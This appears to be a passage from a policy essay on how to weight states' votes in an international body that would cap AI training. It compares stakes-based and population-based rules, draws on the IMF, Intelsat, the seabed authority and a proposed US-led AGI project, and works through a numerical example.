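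These weights are politically awkward. A country of 30 million people that usually divides 90 to 10 would get more votes than a country of 100 million that usually divides 55 to 45, because its majority outnumbers its minority by 24 million people rather than 10 million. A government could therefore gain votes by silencing its opponents at home. Barberà and Jackson would give little weight to a dictator whose vote had nothing to do with what the population wanted, but few treaty conferences would be willing to decide which governments fit that description.

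### Whether opinion on AI limits divides by country

The square-root rule depends heavily on people voting independently. If 100 million people voted by tossing coins, the election would typically be decided by about 8,000 votes, making it far closer than almost any real election. Maaser and Napel (2009), in *More on Equal Representation in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, note that the assumption of independence fails even if people are influenced by the same newspapers. They report that larger elections are only slightly closer than small ones, which might justify raising population to the power of 0.9 instead of 0.5 (the square root). The choice of power makes an enormous difference for countries with populations as unequal as India's and Tuvalu's. Either choice involves assuming that average stakes are equal across countries.

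| Rule | India's votes for each vote of Tuvalu's |
|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 |
| Square root of population | about 370 |
| Population to the power of 0.9 | about 43,000 |
| Population | 140,000 |

The results are similar when a council chooses a point on a scale, such as how strict a cap should be. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) assumes that each government takes the position of its country's median citizen. If opinions are independent, the median citizen of a large country is almost always close to the middle of world opinion. That country's government will often hold the deciding position, so it needs fewer votes than its population suggests. Votes proportional to the square root of population again give every citizen equal influence.

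But once people in the same country tend to think alike, the large country loses this advantage and plain proportionality is fairer. Very small differences between countries are enough. Even if opinion varied a thousand times as much between individuals as between countries, the national differences would move the middle position in a country of 10 million more than twice as much as chance would.

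National differences over AI limits are surely larger than that. A rule reserving frontier development for American and Chinese companies would, almost by definition, set countries against one another. Hopes and fears about a catastrophe probably divide people within every country, but compatriots still share news media, hospitals and an economy that may or may not sell chips. Weights proportional to the total stakes of each country's people therefore seem a much better starting point than square-root weights.

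Kurz and colleagues allow that the designers of a constitution might have moral reasons to ignore current national differences. This argument is more persuasive for a body with general powers than for one that votes only on AI. They also suggest that an organization could use different weights for different subjects, so a conference might weight votes on a catastrophe cap differently from votes on a rule about access to chips.

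In a small council, proportional weights may still give very unequal power, as they did in the council with a 52% member. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, would choose weights that make power itself proportional to population. They measure power with the Shapley value, which is how often a member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join in random order. The adjustment matters less as the number of members grows.

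### Ways to soften the weights

A conference that found proportional weights too harsh on small states could add other rules. The table applies several to the council in which A, B, C and D hold 52%, 20%, 16% and 12% of the votes. The last column shows how many of the 16 possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a limit.

| Rule | Power of A | Power of B | Power of C | Power of D | Divisions that pass |
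|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Majority, with a quarter of the votes shared equally | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 8 |
| Two thirds of votes | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 6 |
| Majority of votes and three of the four states | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Every state has a veto | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Basic votes are votes that every state gets regardless of size. Sharing a quarter of the votes equally would reduce A's share to about 45% and end its control without making a limit harder to pass. In a body of 193 states with equal average stakes, making a tenth of the votes basic would multiply Tuvalu's share by more than 400 and reduce India's by less than two percentage points.

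There is also a mathematical case for basic votes. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (Kirsch and Toth, 2021) looks for the weights that keep a council's votes as close as possible, on average, to a referendum of everyone. If opinion moves together across borders as well as within countries, the best weights are an equal amount for each state plus a share based on population. A state's vote is then a clue to what people elsewhere think, however small the state. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021) also gives each state an equal amount, but adds a term based on the square root of its population. Worries about AI seem to spread across borders, so a modest number of basic votes is reasonable. The argument would be weaker if governments merely copied an ally's vote, because those votes would be poor evidence of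 anyone's opinion.

Under a double majority, a limit needs a majority of the weighted votes and a majority of the states. In the example, a limit passes only if A and at least two other states vote for it. This halves the number of divisions that pass a limit. Two-thirds thresholds and vetoes also make limits harder to pass, and the two-thirds rule leaves D with no power.

All three devices favor whoever benefits from the status quo. If companies may train whatever they like until the council adopts a limit, a double majority helps those companies. If the treaty instead banned training above a certain size unless the council approved it, the same double majority would work against them. Small states should therefore care about the default at least as much as their number of votes.

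Barberà and Jackson show that if opponents of a change typically lose γ times as much as its supporters gain, and the weights don't already reflect this, the best threshold is γ/(γ + 1) of the votes. If opponents lose twice as much, for example, the threshold should be two-thirds. If the supporters of an AI limit typically gained three times what its opponents lost, a quarter of the votes should be enough to pass it. When officials measure the stakes for each decision, the weights already include this difference, and any threshold other than half counts it twice.

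Two chambers can do much the same as a double majority, but they also let national delegations split their votes according to opinion at home. States could have one vote each in the first chamber and weighted votes, split this way, in the second. Splitting the votes would have prevented the mistaken result in which 36 million people got their way against 64 million. Napel points out that no single list of weights can reproduce some two-chamber arrangements, so a conference would have to examine directly how much power those arrangements give each state.

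A veto can sometimes be written as a weight. Napel does this for the UN Security Council by giving its five permanent members 7 votes each and the other ten members 1 each, with 39 needed to pass. A veto can also follow from stakes. In an example from Barberà and Jackson, three countries' votes each weigh 1, except that a no from the third country weighs more than 2 because it indicates an unusually large loss. The third country can therefore block any proposal alone. A country that a treaty would bar from frontier development might have a claim to such a veto over the ban, but this would not justify a permanent veto over every other decision.

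Vetoes also affect who benefits from a treaty. In the bargaining model of *Voting and vetoing* (1996), members without a veto get no share of the gains from the committee's decisions. Real negotiations are less extreme, but if only frontier states had vetoes, they could demand most of any shared computing power or compensation fund.

The best argument for giving frontier states a veto is that they might otherwise stay out. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, by the economists Antonin Macé and Rafael Treibich, starts from weights proportional to stakes and then covers the case where states join only when it suits them. The states with the least reason to cooperate then need extra weight, and some may need a veto if nobody can enforce the decisions. For an AI limit, the states with the least reason to cooperate would probably be those that can do the most on their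 own. Giving them extra votes could be justified if the alternative is a treaty that doesn't cover the main developers. But those votes would reflect bargaining strength, so it would be more honest to list them separately from votes based on stakes and give them an expiry date.

### Threats, bribes and control of the chips

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would count charisma, reputation, manipulation, threats, bribes and the strength of organized groups as part of a person's power, along with formal votes, but not political skill or the ability to give good reasons. Their test is whether voters have accepted publicly stated reasons after thinking about them. By this test, an American engineer can legitimately convince Brazil's delegates that inspectors can verify a cap, but an American official can't legitimately offer them cheap chips in return for their votes.

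The United States, with its export controls on chips, is well placed to make such offers and threats. Suppose four states hold 34%, 26%, 22% and 18% of the votes, in proportion to their stakes, and the largest controls the supply of chips. It starts with half of the power. If it can make the smallest state vote its way by threatening to cut off supplies, it controls 52% of the votes, which is enough to decide every outcome.

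If the conference followed Brighouse and Fleurbaey strictly, it would cut the chip supplier's own votes to 16%, so that these and the small state's 18%, which the supplier controls, add up to the supplier's 34% stake. This gives the right result if the small state would have voted against the supplier without the threat. If the small state would have agreed with the supplier anyway, the two together deserve 52% of the votes but get only 34%. To tell which case applies, officials would have to know how the small state would have voted without the threat, which the vote itself is supposed to reveal.

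Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit they have no practical way to make such adjustments. They would rather eliminate illegitimate influence as far as possible, and they reject bribery even when the briber has too few votes. A treaty could follow this advice by guaranteeing members a supply of chips that doesn't depend on how they vote. Secret ballots would also make threats and bribes less effective, though citizens would no longer know how their governments had voted.

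Chip suppliers have another advantage, because they can help to enforce a limit or refuse to. In *Abiding by the Vote*, Schneider and Slantchev (2012) model international decisions in which votes aren't binding and both supporters and opponents can spend resources to get their way. Voting then reveals what each side wants. In such a world, a weighted majority for a training cap might still have some effect by showing the cap's supporters that they have enough allies to share the burden of enforcing it. But if the countries that make the chips were all in the minority, the majority would have few ways to stop a large training run.

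Frontier states can also threaten to leave the treaty. Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard exit as a form of power, but warn that people often overestimate how freely others can use it, as when someone justifies harsh management by saying that workers can quit. The warning applies here too, because a frontier state that left could go back to training larger systems, but if Kenya left, its people would face the same danger as before.

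## What existing international bodies and AI proposals weight votes by

States have often agreed to unequal votes, but rarely because some people had more at stake than others. In the decades after the Second World War, about a fifth of intergovernmental organizations used weighted voting, about 45% gave members equal votes and decided by majority, and 35% required unanimity. These figures come from *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Where weights exist, they mostly follow trade, money or use of a shared system. Officials can count these easily, and the states with the most of them are usually the ones whose membership matters most.

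### Trade shares in commodity agreements

The agreements on cocoa, coffee and similar goods come closest to weighting votes by stakes. Under the 2010 cocoa agreement, exporting countries hold 1,000 votes in total and importing countries hold another 1,000. Each member starts with five votes, the rest are distributed according to how much cocoa each member trades, and no member may hold more than 400. A proposal needs a majority of the votes on each side, or two thirds for some decisions. If exporters back a plan by 600 to 400 and importers reject it by 550 to 450, it fails, even though it has 1,050 of the 2,000 votes.

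In February 2026, governments met in Geneva and settled the text of a successor, UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026). (UNCTAD is the UN's trade and development body.) The agreement still divides members into exporters and importers, and the posts of chair and vice-chair alternate between the two groups each year.

Trade volume is a fair measure of how much money a country has at stake in cocoa, but not of how much that money matters to the country. A tonne counts the same for a country that exports little else as for one with many other industries, and farmers have no votes. Most of the exporters are developing countries, and together they can block any measure the importing countries want, but this power hasn't made farmers prosperous. The first cocoa agreement dates from 1972, and the newest still lists a living income for producers among its objectives.

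Forethought's overview explains that weighted voting suited these bodies because their work was narrow and what to count was easy to define. AI limits have no unit as obvious as tonnes of cocoa. Advanced chips or computing power would be easiest to count, but votes based on them would go to those with AI capability, and people who bear only risk would get none.

### Economic size in the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble. Each member has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its votes, and affects how much it can borrow. Negotiators start from this formula:

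quota share is proportional to (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each item is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold. Variability comes nearest to measuring a borrower's stake, since a country with unstable foreign income is more likely to need a loan, but it counts for only 15%. Raising the total to the power of 0.95 slightly narrows the gaps between countries, so a country that scores 100 times as much as another gets about 79 times the quota.

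About 5.5% of all IMF votes are basic votes, which members share equally. These make up nearly all of Tuvalu's votes. The table compares members' approximate shares of IMF votes with their shares of UN General Assembly votes and of world population. If every person had the same stake, weighting votes by stakes would mean weighting them by population.

| | General Assembly | IMF | World population |
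|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 16.5% | 4% |
| China | 0.5% | 6.1% | 17% |
| India | 0.5% | 2.6% | 18% |
| Nigeria | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |

The IMF's voting weights favor lenders, although the people of a borrowing country usually have the most at stake in a loan decision, because the loan's conditions may determine which hospitals and schools stay open. Forethought's overview reports that developing countries have long complained that they have too few votes and that loan conditions are too strict as a result.

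Small members also share representatives on the executive board, while large ones have their own. A shared representative casts the whole group's votes together, so if a country disagrees with its group, its votes count for the other side. The board rarely takes formal votes, but members negotiate knowing who would win one.

Amending the IMF's founding articles or changing its quotas requires 85% of the votes. The United States holds about 16.5% and is the only member that can block such a change alone. Forethought judges that the United States now has too many votes and China too few, but the United States can veto a correction. An AI treaty that weighted votes by who leads in 2026 could face the same problem sooner, because positions in AI change faster than shares of the world economy.

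### When developing states accepted unequal votes

In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries, many of them newly independent, campaigned against weighted voting. Their equal votes gave them a majority in the General Assembly. In 1964 they set up UNCTAD as an alternative to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), where Western states led tariff negotiations. UNCTAD gave states equal votes and organized them into formal political blocs. It also had a conciliation procedure for finding a common position before a vote, but according to Forethought's overview, nobody ever used it because the blocs reached consensus informally.

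Some developing countries nevertheless kept supporting weighted voting in commodity agreements and development banks, probably because they benefited from it. In a commodity agreement, exporters as a group had half the votes, however rich the importers were. In a development bank, lenders would put in more money if they kept control of it, and borrowers with few votes still got their loans.

The World Bank's agency for insuring foreign investments reduces the effect of its weighting by adding votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, weights votes by contributions and has about 100 members, many of them developing countries. China holds a little over a quarter of the votes, so it can block decisions that need 75%. The United States has a similar veto in the IMF.

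So these states do not seem to have rejected all unequal voting. They objected to weights that followed wealth, kept them in a permanent minority and gave them little in return. Weights based on stakes would treat populous developing countries far better than the IMF does. But a training limit, unlike IMF membership, does not come with access to loans, so a developing country that accepted a small share of the votes on it would have reason to ask for something else, such as cheap access to medical AI.

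### Use of the system in Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organization that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 and weighted votes by each member's expected use of the network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how this weighting favored the United States. Officials estimated use from international telephone traffic but also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers, which added calls between the American mainland and Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with about 60% of the votes. States that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them, which kept the American share above half.

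The other founders got some protection. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. But for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the United States could then proceed with only those three countries' support.

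Use of a satellite network is a reasonable measure of stakes for people who already make international calls, but it misses those who would start once the network existed. The 17% ceiling also meant that newcomers' votes could not keep up with their use. Developing countries still benefited, because Intelsat had to charge every country the same prices. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poor countries paid less too.

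Developing countries owed these benefits mainly to the Cold War. The United States wanted to win them over before the Soviet Union did, and a network that served only rich countries would not have done that. After the Cold War, rich members lost interest in the arrangement, and they privatized Intelsat in 2001. Developing countries' votes were not enough to secure the benefits once the Cold War motive was gone.

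American control lasted only nine years. The founding agreement was temporary and required the members to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973. The permanent agreement capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and added an assembly in which each state had one vote.

### Kinds of interest in the seabed body, and capability in the atomic agency

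The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Its 36-member council gives each state one vote but groups members by type of interest. Four seats go to the largest consumers of the kinds of minerals found there, four to the largest investors in seabed mining, and four to countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. The other 24 include six for developing states with special interests, such as those that are landlocked or have large populations.

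Important decisions need the support of two thirds of the council, and a majority of any chamber can block them. Each of the three groups of four is a chamber, and the developing states in the remaining seats form a fourth. Three of the four big consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. Everyone must agree on how to divide the proceeds of mining.

The design accounts for the different stakes people can have as buyers, investors, competitors or owners of a common resource, which no single index captures well. But it doesn't account for the size of those stakes, since each chamber has the same power to block. The developing states' power to block matters a lot because nobody may mine under the authority's rules without a license. But by the end of 2025 the authority had not licensed any commercial mining, so developing states had no proceeds to share.

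The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons, allocates some of its board seats by technical capability. Of the 35 seats, 13 normally go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. Each board member has one vote. The 13 together can't pass anything without other members' support, but they can block the budget and the choice of a director, which require a two-thirds majority.

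States without advanced nuclear industries thus hold most of the seats, but they have less control than it seems. The agency can only report a violator to the UN Security Council, where five nuclear-armed states have vetoes. Most of its inspections also take place in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

An AI agency on this model would presumably reserve seats for the United States and China. One could defend that by citing their expertise, though Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have experts persuade the other members, not outvote them.

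### One member, one vote in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led body based in Shanghai, gives its members equal votes. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, its founding agreement requires two thirds of the members to be present at the council, which tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting. Once all 38 founding members reported by Cao and Sun had ratified the agreement, at least 26 would have to attend. If 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes could pass a proposal.

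The council will set members' budget contributions using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and may take account of how developed a country is and what it can afford. Rich members will therefore pay more without getting more votes, unlike in the IMF, where larger contributions bring more votes.

On paper, this gives small and poor states a large share of the votes. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, the first 29 signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries. Those 22 would have had more than two thirds of the votes, even without Russia, Brazil and the other signatories.

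But Magliveras points out that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two of those three countries could then make binding decisions about procedure and money before most signatories had joined. The council can also accept money from companies and other outside donors, so a state might use funding to gain more influence than its single vote gives it.

The organization covers only civilian AI. Its listed functions include sharing technology, training people and aligning governance rules and standards, but not licensing or stopping AI training runs. Tanzania will have the same vote as China, but only on matters within these functions, such as which training courses to offer.

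### A 52% share for the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a body with far more control over frontier AI and votes divided far less equally. It would build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and its members would ban large training runs outside the project. Forethought models the plan on Intelsat and calls it a work in progress.

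Votes would be weighted by ownership share. The United States would hold 52%. Eight other founders would hold 15% between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own. They would divide half of it equally and half by population.

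Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so votes would formally follow contributions. But the United States would hold a majority because of its bargaining strength. Forethought thinks it would refuse anything less, since it could probably dominate AI without a treaty. Forethought concedes that such a narrow group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that the likely alternative is one country deciding everything.

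It is unclear whether the 10% would carry votes. The plan says votes follow equity, but its draft treaty mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership, and a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. If the shares carried votes and all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualified, India and China would each get about 1% of the votes and Nigeria about 0.2%. The average American would have more than 100 times the voting share of the average person in those 184 countries.

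Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement, although it may be the only real check on the United States. If the two-thirds threshold applied only to votes that countries actually held, the US share would depend on which other countries held votes.

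| Countries with votes | Equity with votes | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67% | 78% |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77% | 68% |
| Founders and countries that bought the whole 23% | 90% | 58% |
| All of these | 100% | 52% |

In the first two cases, the United States alone would have two thirds of the votes. Companies could keep it at two thirds by buying the shares for sale, since those shares would then have no votes. The drafters could prevent this by measuring the two thirds against all equity and restoring the founders' separate vote.

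The other founders would also have protections that don't depend on votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centers, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. Nobody could decrypt the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Countries outside the founding group would have none of these powers.

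Members would vote on whether a country was in good standing, and a country that lost the vote would lose its share of the profits and its access to trade in AI products. A government that criticized the project might fear losing both.

Like Intelsat's founders, members would have to negotiate permanent arrangements, within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat at that stage, but it would have much less reason to give one up after AGI, because by then it might not need the other members' money or expertise.

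### Supervision without votes

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization, published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) with contributors from Chinese companies and foreign universities. The paper proposes a UN-centered system in which developers with the most advanced technology take responsibility for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models. Countries' duties would vary with their level of development and technical capacity. The paper also calls for safeguarding "the effective exercise of supervisory rights by affected parties".

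That phrase comes close to the all-affected principle, but the framework doesn't attach votes to it or specify who counts as affected. It also recommends hearings on major decisions and ways for the public to give feedback and monitor how governments carry out policy. Such rights might help a Kenyan group obtain a safety assessment or challenge it in public, but they would not let the group stop a training run.

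The framework proposes emergency procedures for suspending dangerous research, and someone would need the power to start them. Affected parties' supervisory rights would be worth much more if those parties could demand an independent review and training had to pause until it was finished.

### Powerful states that can stay away

The World AI Cooperation Organization treats its members equally but has no control over frontier training, while Forethought's project would have strong control over it but give most countries almost no say. Earlier bodies also combined equal votes with limited power. Powerful states accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly after making sure that most of its resolutions would not be binding. Forethought's overview adds that Western countries accepted equal votes in GATT because it was mainly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. The overview attributes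 the failure of a more ambitious trade organization, planned in the 1940s, to the lack of extra votes for Western powers.

Concessions on voting power can satisfy a government's negotiators and still fail to win approval at home, as happened with the United States and the seabed authority. President Reagan refused to sign the original treaty in 1982 over several of its mining provisions, including how the authority would make decisions. Negotiators rewrote those provisions in 1994, introduced the chambers and guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined. The Clinton administration signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out because it wanted weighted voting, though decision-making was only one of Reagan's objections.

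Other countries went ahead without the United States, but they could not bind it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. Seabed mining by one country leaves most of the ocean floor untouched. A frontier state staying out of an AI agreement would be a bigger problem, because even one developer outside a training limit could create the danger the limit was meant to prevent.

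Powerful states can also pressure the other members of a body by leaving it. When some GATT members resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the largest trading powers agreed to leave and form the World Trade Organization. Although the other members had equal votes in GATT, they had to accept the whole package or lose their trading rights with those powers. Forethought's overview quotes a description of these members as having "little choice but to capitulate".

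Brighouse and Fleurbaey count the ability to leave a body as power, along with voice inside it, so their principle, strictly applied, would give fewer votes to a state that can leave easily. But that would make leaving more attractive. States that can't escape the effects of a decision would have the best claim to extra votes, and other members wouldn't worry about them leaving.

People without votes might be better off under an unfair treaty. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% with no limit. A fair vote would produce a strict cap that could cut this to 4%, but the leading frontier state would stay out, leaving the chance at 9%. If giving that state extra votes produced a weaker cap that it would obey, and the chance fell to 6%, everyone exposed to the catastrophe would be safer than under the fair vote. But the frontier state has a strong incentive to say it will stay out, whether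 or not it means to.

Past bargains suggest that the United States often settles for less than a majority. It has about 16.5% of the votes in the IMF, enough to block the biggest changes. In ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, the European Union has about 46% of the votes, while the United States, China and four other members have about 9% each. The United States and China accepted this with the protection that many important decisions must be unanimous. Sharing control of fusion research means giving up much less than sharing control of frontier AI, so neither case proves that the United States would accept similar terms. But both are reasons to doubt that 52% is the lowest share it would accept.

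Other states can also make staying out less attractive. European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but they lacked the technology and accepted the best terms they could get. Other states have more leverage over AI, because American companies depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Asian manufacturers. Forethought's plan suggests that supplier countries could threaten to withhold equipment or to sell it to China. If they used this leverage only for themselves, they would get good seats and the rest of the world would gain little. The World Internet Conference would try to discourage arbitrary withdrawal by damaging a country's reputation, which seems a weak penalty for a state that expects a large military or economic advantage from leaving.

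The Security Council's voting rules suggest how a treaty could give frontier states enough power to get them to join without leaving other states powerless. The five permanent members insisted on vetoes, and small countries insisted in return that a resolution need nine of the 15 votes. Seven of the ten elected members can therefore block a resolution that all five permanent members want. An AI treaty could let frontier states block tighter limits only if a large enough group of other states could block looser ones. The starting limit would then be very hard to change in either direction, so other states would need to secure a strict one before they signed.

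## A worked division of influence over a limit on AI training

No existing body weights votes purely by stakes, so this section uses an invented example to show how much influence developing states, excluded states and risk-only populations would have. The example has 100 people, each with 40 years left to live. Twenty live in frontier states, which is close to the American and Chinese share of the world's population. Fifteen live in other rich member states of the treaty body, 40 in developing member states and 15 in excluded states. The last 10 are a risk-only population, counted separately wherever they live.

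They vote on a ten-year cap on the computation that developers may use to train an AI system. The cap would delay new medicines and other products. Because of this delay, each person would lose 0.6 years of healthy life in frontier states, 0.4 in other rich members, 0.3 in developing members and 0.1 in excluded states. The risk-only population would lose nothing. The cap would also make a catastrophe that kills everyone less likely.

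### Three sizes of danger

A cap that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 1 percentage point is worth 1% of 40 years, or 0.4 years, to each person. Someone in a developing member state loses 0.3 years of benefits, which leaves a net stake of 0.1 years in favor of the cap. The 40 people in that group together have 4 votes. Each person in a frontier state has a net stake of 0.2 years against the cap, so those 20 people also have 4 votes. The table gives each person's net stake and each group's share of the votes for three sizes of risk reduction.

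| Group | 0.1 points | 1 point | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier states (20 people) | 0.56 against, 40% | 0.2 against, 24% | 1.4 for, 17% |
| Other rich members (15) | 0.36 against, 19% | 0 | 1.6 for, 14% |
| Developing members (40) | 0.26 against, 37% | 0.1 for, 24% | 1.7 for, 40% |
| Excluded states (15) | 0.06 against, 3% | 0.3 for, 27% | 1.9 for, 17% |
| Risk-only population (10) | 0.04 for, 1% | 0.4 for, 24% | 2.0 for, 12% |
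| Result | fails 99 to 1 | passes 76 to 24 | passes unanimously |

Under the cap, the 100 people would lose a combined 31.5 years of benefits, but they would gain 40 years for each percentage point of risk it removed. The cap would therefore pass if it removed more than about 0.79 percentage points.

When the cap removes 5 points, every group's share of the votes is within four percentage points of its share of the population. The danger is the same for everyone and much larger than the lost benefits, so differences in those benefits barely affect the vote shares.

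At lower levels of risk, the shares depend heavily on the estimate of how much risk the cap removes. The risk-only population has 1% of the votes if the cap removes 0.1 points and 24% if it removes 1 point. Developing members have 16% if it removes 0.9 points and 30% if it removes 1.1, and no forecaster could tell those two figures apart. Frontier states have between 38% and 44% if officials think the cap would remove 0.75 points or less, but only 24% if they think it would remove 1 point, so they have a reason to play down the cap's effect.

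The calculation also assumes that the cap prevents the catastrophe permanently. If it only postponed the danger by ten years, removing 1 point would be worth about 0.1 years to each person instead of 0.4. The cap would then fail by 22.5 votes to 1, and people in excluded states would have no votes because they would each gain and lose 0.1 years. So before anyone calculates the weights, the conference needs to know what developers and governments would do with the ten years.

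### When gains and losses cancel out

People in the other rich member states gain 0.4 years of safety and lose 0.4 years of benefits when the cap removes 1 point, so they get no votes. If the cap removed 0.75 points, the largest group, 40 of the 100 people, would get no votes, although each of them would have 0.3 years to gain and 0.3 to lose.

If the estimates were exactly right, this would do those people no harm, because they would be equally well off either way. But the estimates will be wrong, and individual stakes can also cancel out in an average. Suppose that five of the 15 people in the other rich states would lose 0.7 years of benefits, five would lose 0.4 and five would lose 0.1. The average is still 0.4, but ten of them have a net stake of 0.3, half for the cap and half against it. If each person's stake were measured separately, the group would have 3 votes, or 15% of the total.

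One alternative is to count gross stakes, adding each person's gains and losses together instead of subtracting one from the other. Angell and Huseby seem to favor something like this, since their measure rises with the number of interests a decision affects. *The Axiom of Consent* gives a related reason. It separates the question of who is exposed to a decision from whether the decision does good overall, so a favorable forecast can't remove someone from the list of affected people. This argument concerns setting one person's benefit against another's harm, but it could also apply to gains and losses within one life.

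With gross stakes and a cap that removes 1 point, the other rich members would have 17% of the votes. The risk-only population's share would fall from 24% to 6%, because its members have only one thing at stake. Gross counting favors people whom a decision affects in several ways, and these people often already use a lot of AI.

Weighting votes by gross stakes can also pick the worse option. Suppose one person would gain 10 units from a rule and lose 9, while three others would each lose 5 and gain nothing. The rule passes 19 to 15, because the first person's gains and losses are added together. Yet that person ends up only 1 unit better off, while the others lose 15 in total. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's guarantee, that the option with the larger total wins, holds only for net stakes.

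Gross stakes are also easier to inflate. If AI would raise a worker's pay by 5 units and her rent by 5, she has a gross stake of 10 and a net stake of zero. If votes followed gross stakes, an official could get more votes for her country by listing more effects that cancel out.

A better solution is to calculate the size of each person's net stake under several forecasts and average the results. With equal weight on the three forecasts in the table, the other rich members would each have an average stake of 0.65 years. The five groups would get about 20%, 14%, 39%, 16% and 11% of the votes, almost exactly their shares of the population. This is mainly because the most serious forecast accounts for about four fifths of the total stakes. A conference that took a 5-point reduction seriously could therefore give everyone one vote and get nearly the same result with far less work.

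### Other ways to divide the votes

The next table compares several rules when the cap removes 1 point of risk. The last column shows how much the cap would have to remove to pass.

| Basis for votes | Frontier states | Other rich members | Developing members | Excluded states | Risk-only | Passes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net stakes | 24% | 0 | 24% | 27% | 24% | 0.79 points |
| Net stakes, three member groups only | 50% | 0 | 50% | no vote | no vote | 1 point |
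| Gross stakes | 28% | 17% | 39% | 10% | 6% | 0.75 points |
| Net stakes with priority weights | 12% | 0 | 24% | 27% | 36% | 0.64 points |
| Population | 20% | 15% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 0.75 points |

Leaving out the excluded states and the risk-only population makes the cap harder to pass, because they have the least to lose from it. Suppose the cap would remove 0.9 points. It passes by 9.9 to 5.4 if everyone votes, but fails by 5.4 to 2.4 if only the three member groups do.

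The priority weights in the table count each unit of gain or loss once for people in rich states, twice for people in developing and excluded states, and three times for the risk-only population. These weights don't change the result when the cap removes 1 point. If it removed 0.7 points, the cap would fail by 9 to 5.5 without the weights but pass by 13.8 to 9.8 with them.

Priority for the worse off helps the cap here because the example assumes that the poorest people have the least to lose from it. Bostrom argues the opposite, on the grounds that people whose lives are hard now have less to lose from a gamble on advanced AI and more to gain, and that many who are old or sick can't wait for better odds. If developing members lost 0.6 years from the cap and frontier states lost 0.3, developing members would oppose the cap instead of supporting it, and their share of the votes would rise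 from 24% to 43%. With a 1-point reduction, the cap would still pass, but only by 57 to 43.

Votes by population do almost as well as votes by net stakes in this example. They give the wrong result only if the cap removes between 0.75 and 0.79 points, and the resulting loss is small. At 0.77 points, the 100 people would lose a total of 0.7 years if the cap passed on equal votes.

This is partly luck, because developing members have the deciding votes and their loss of 0.3 years happens to be close to the average. Suppose they lost only 0.1 years each and people in frontier states lost 1. The total loss would still be 31.5 years, so the cap would still need to remove 0.79 points to be worthwhile. But with equal votes, it would pass if it removed more than 0.25. The minority in frontier states would then have a good case for extra votes.

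Votes based on investment would give a different result. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026 and China 10%, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). If votes followed these figures, frontier states would have 82% and other states 18%. The cap would pass only if it benefited people in frontier states, so it would have to remove more than 1.5 points, almost twice the amount that would justify it for everyone together.

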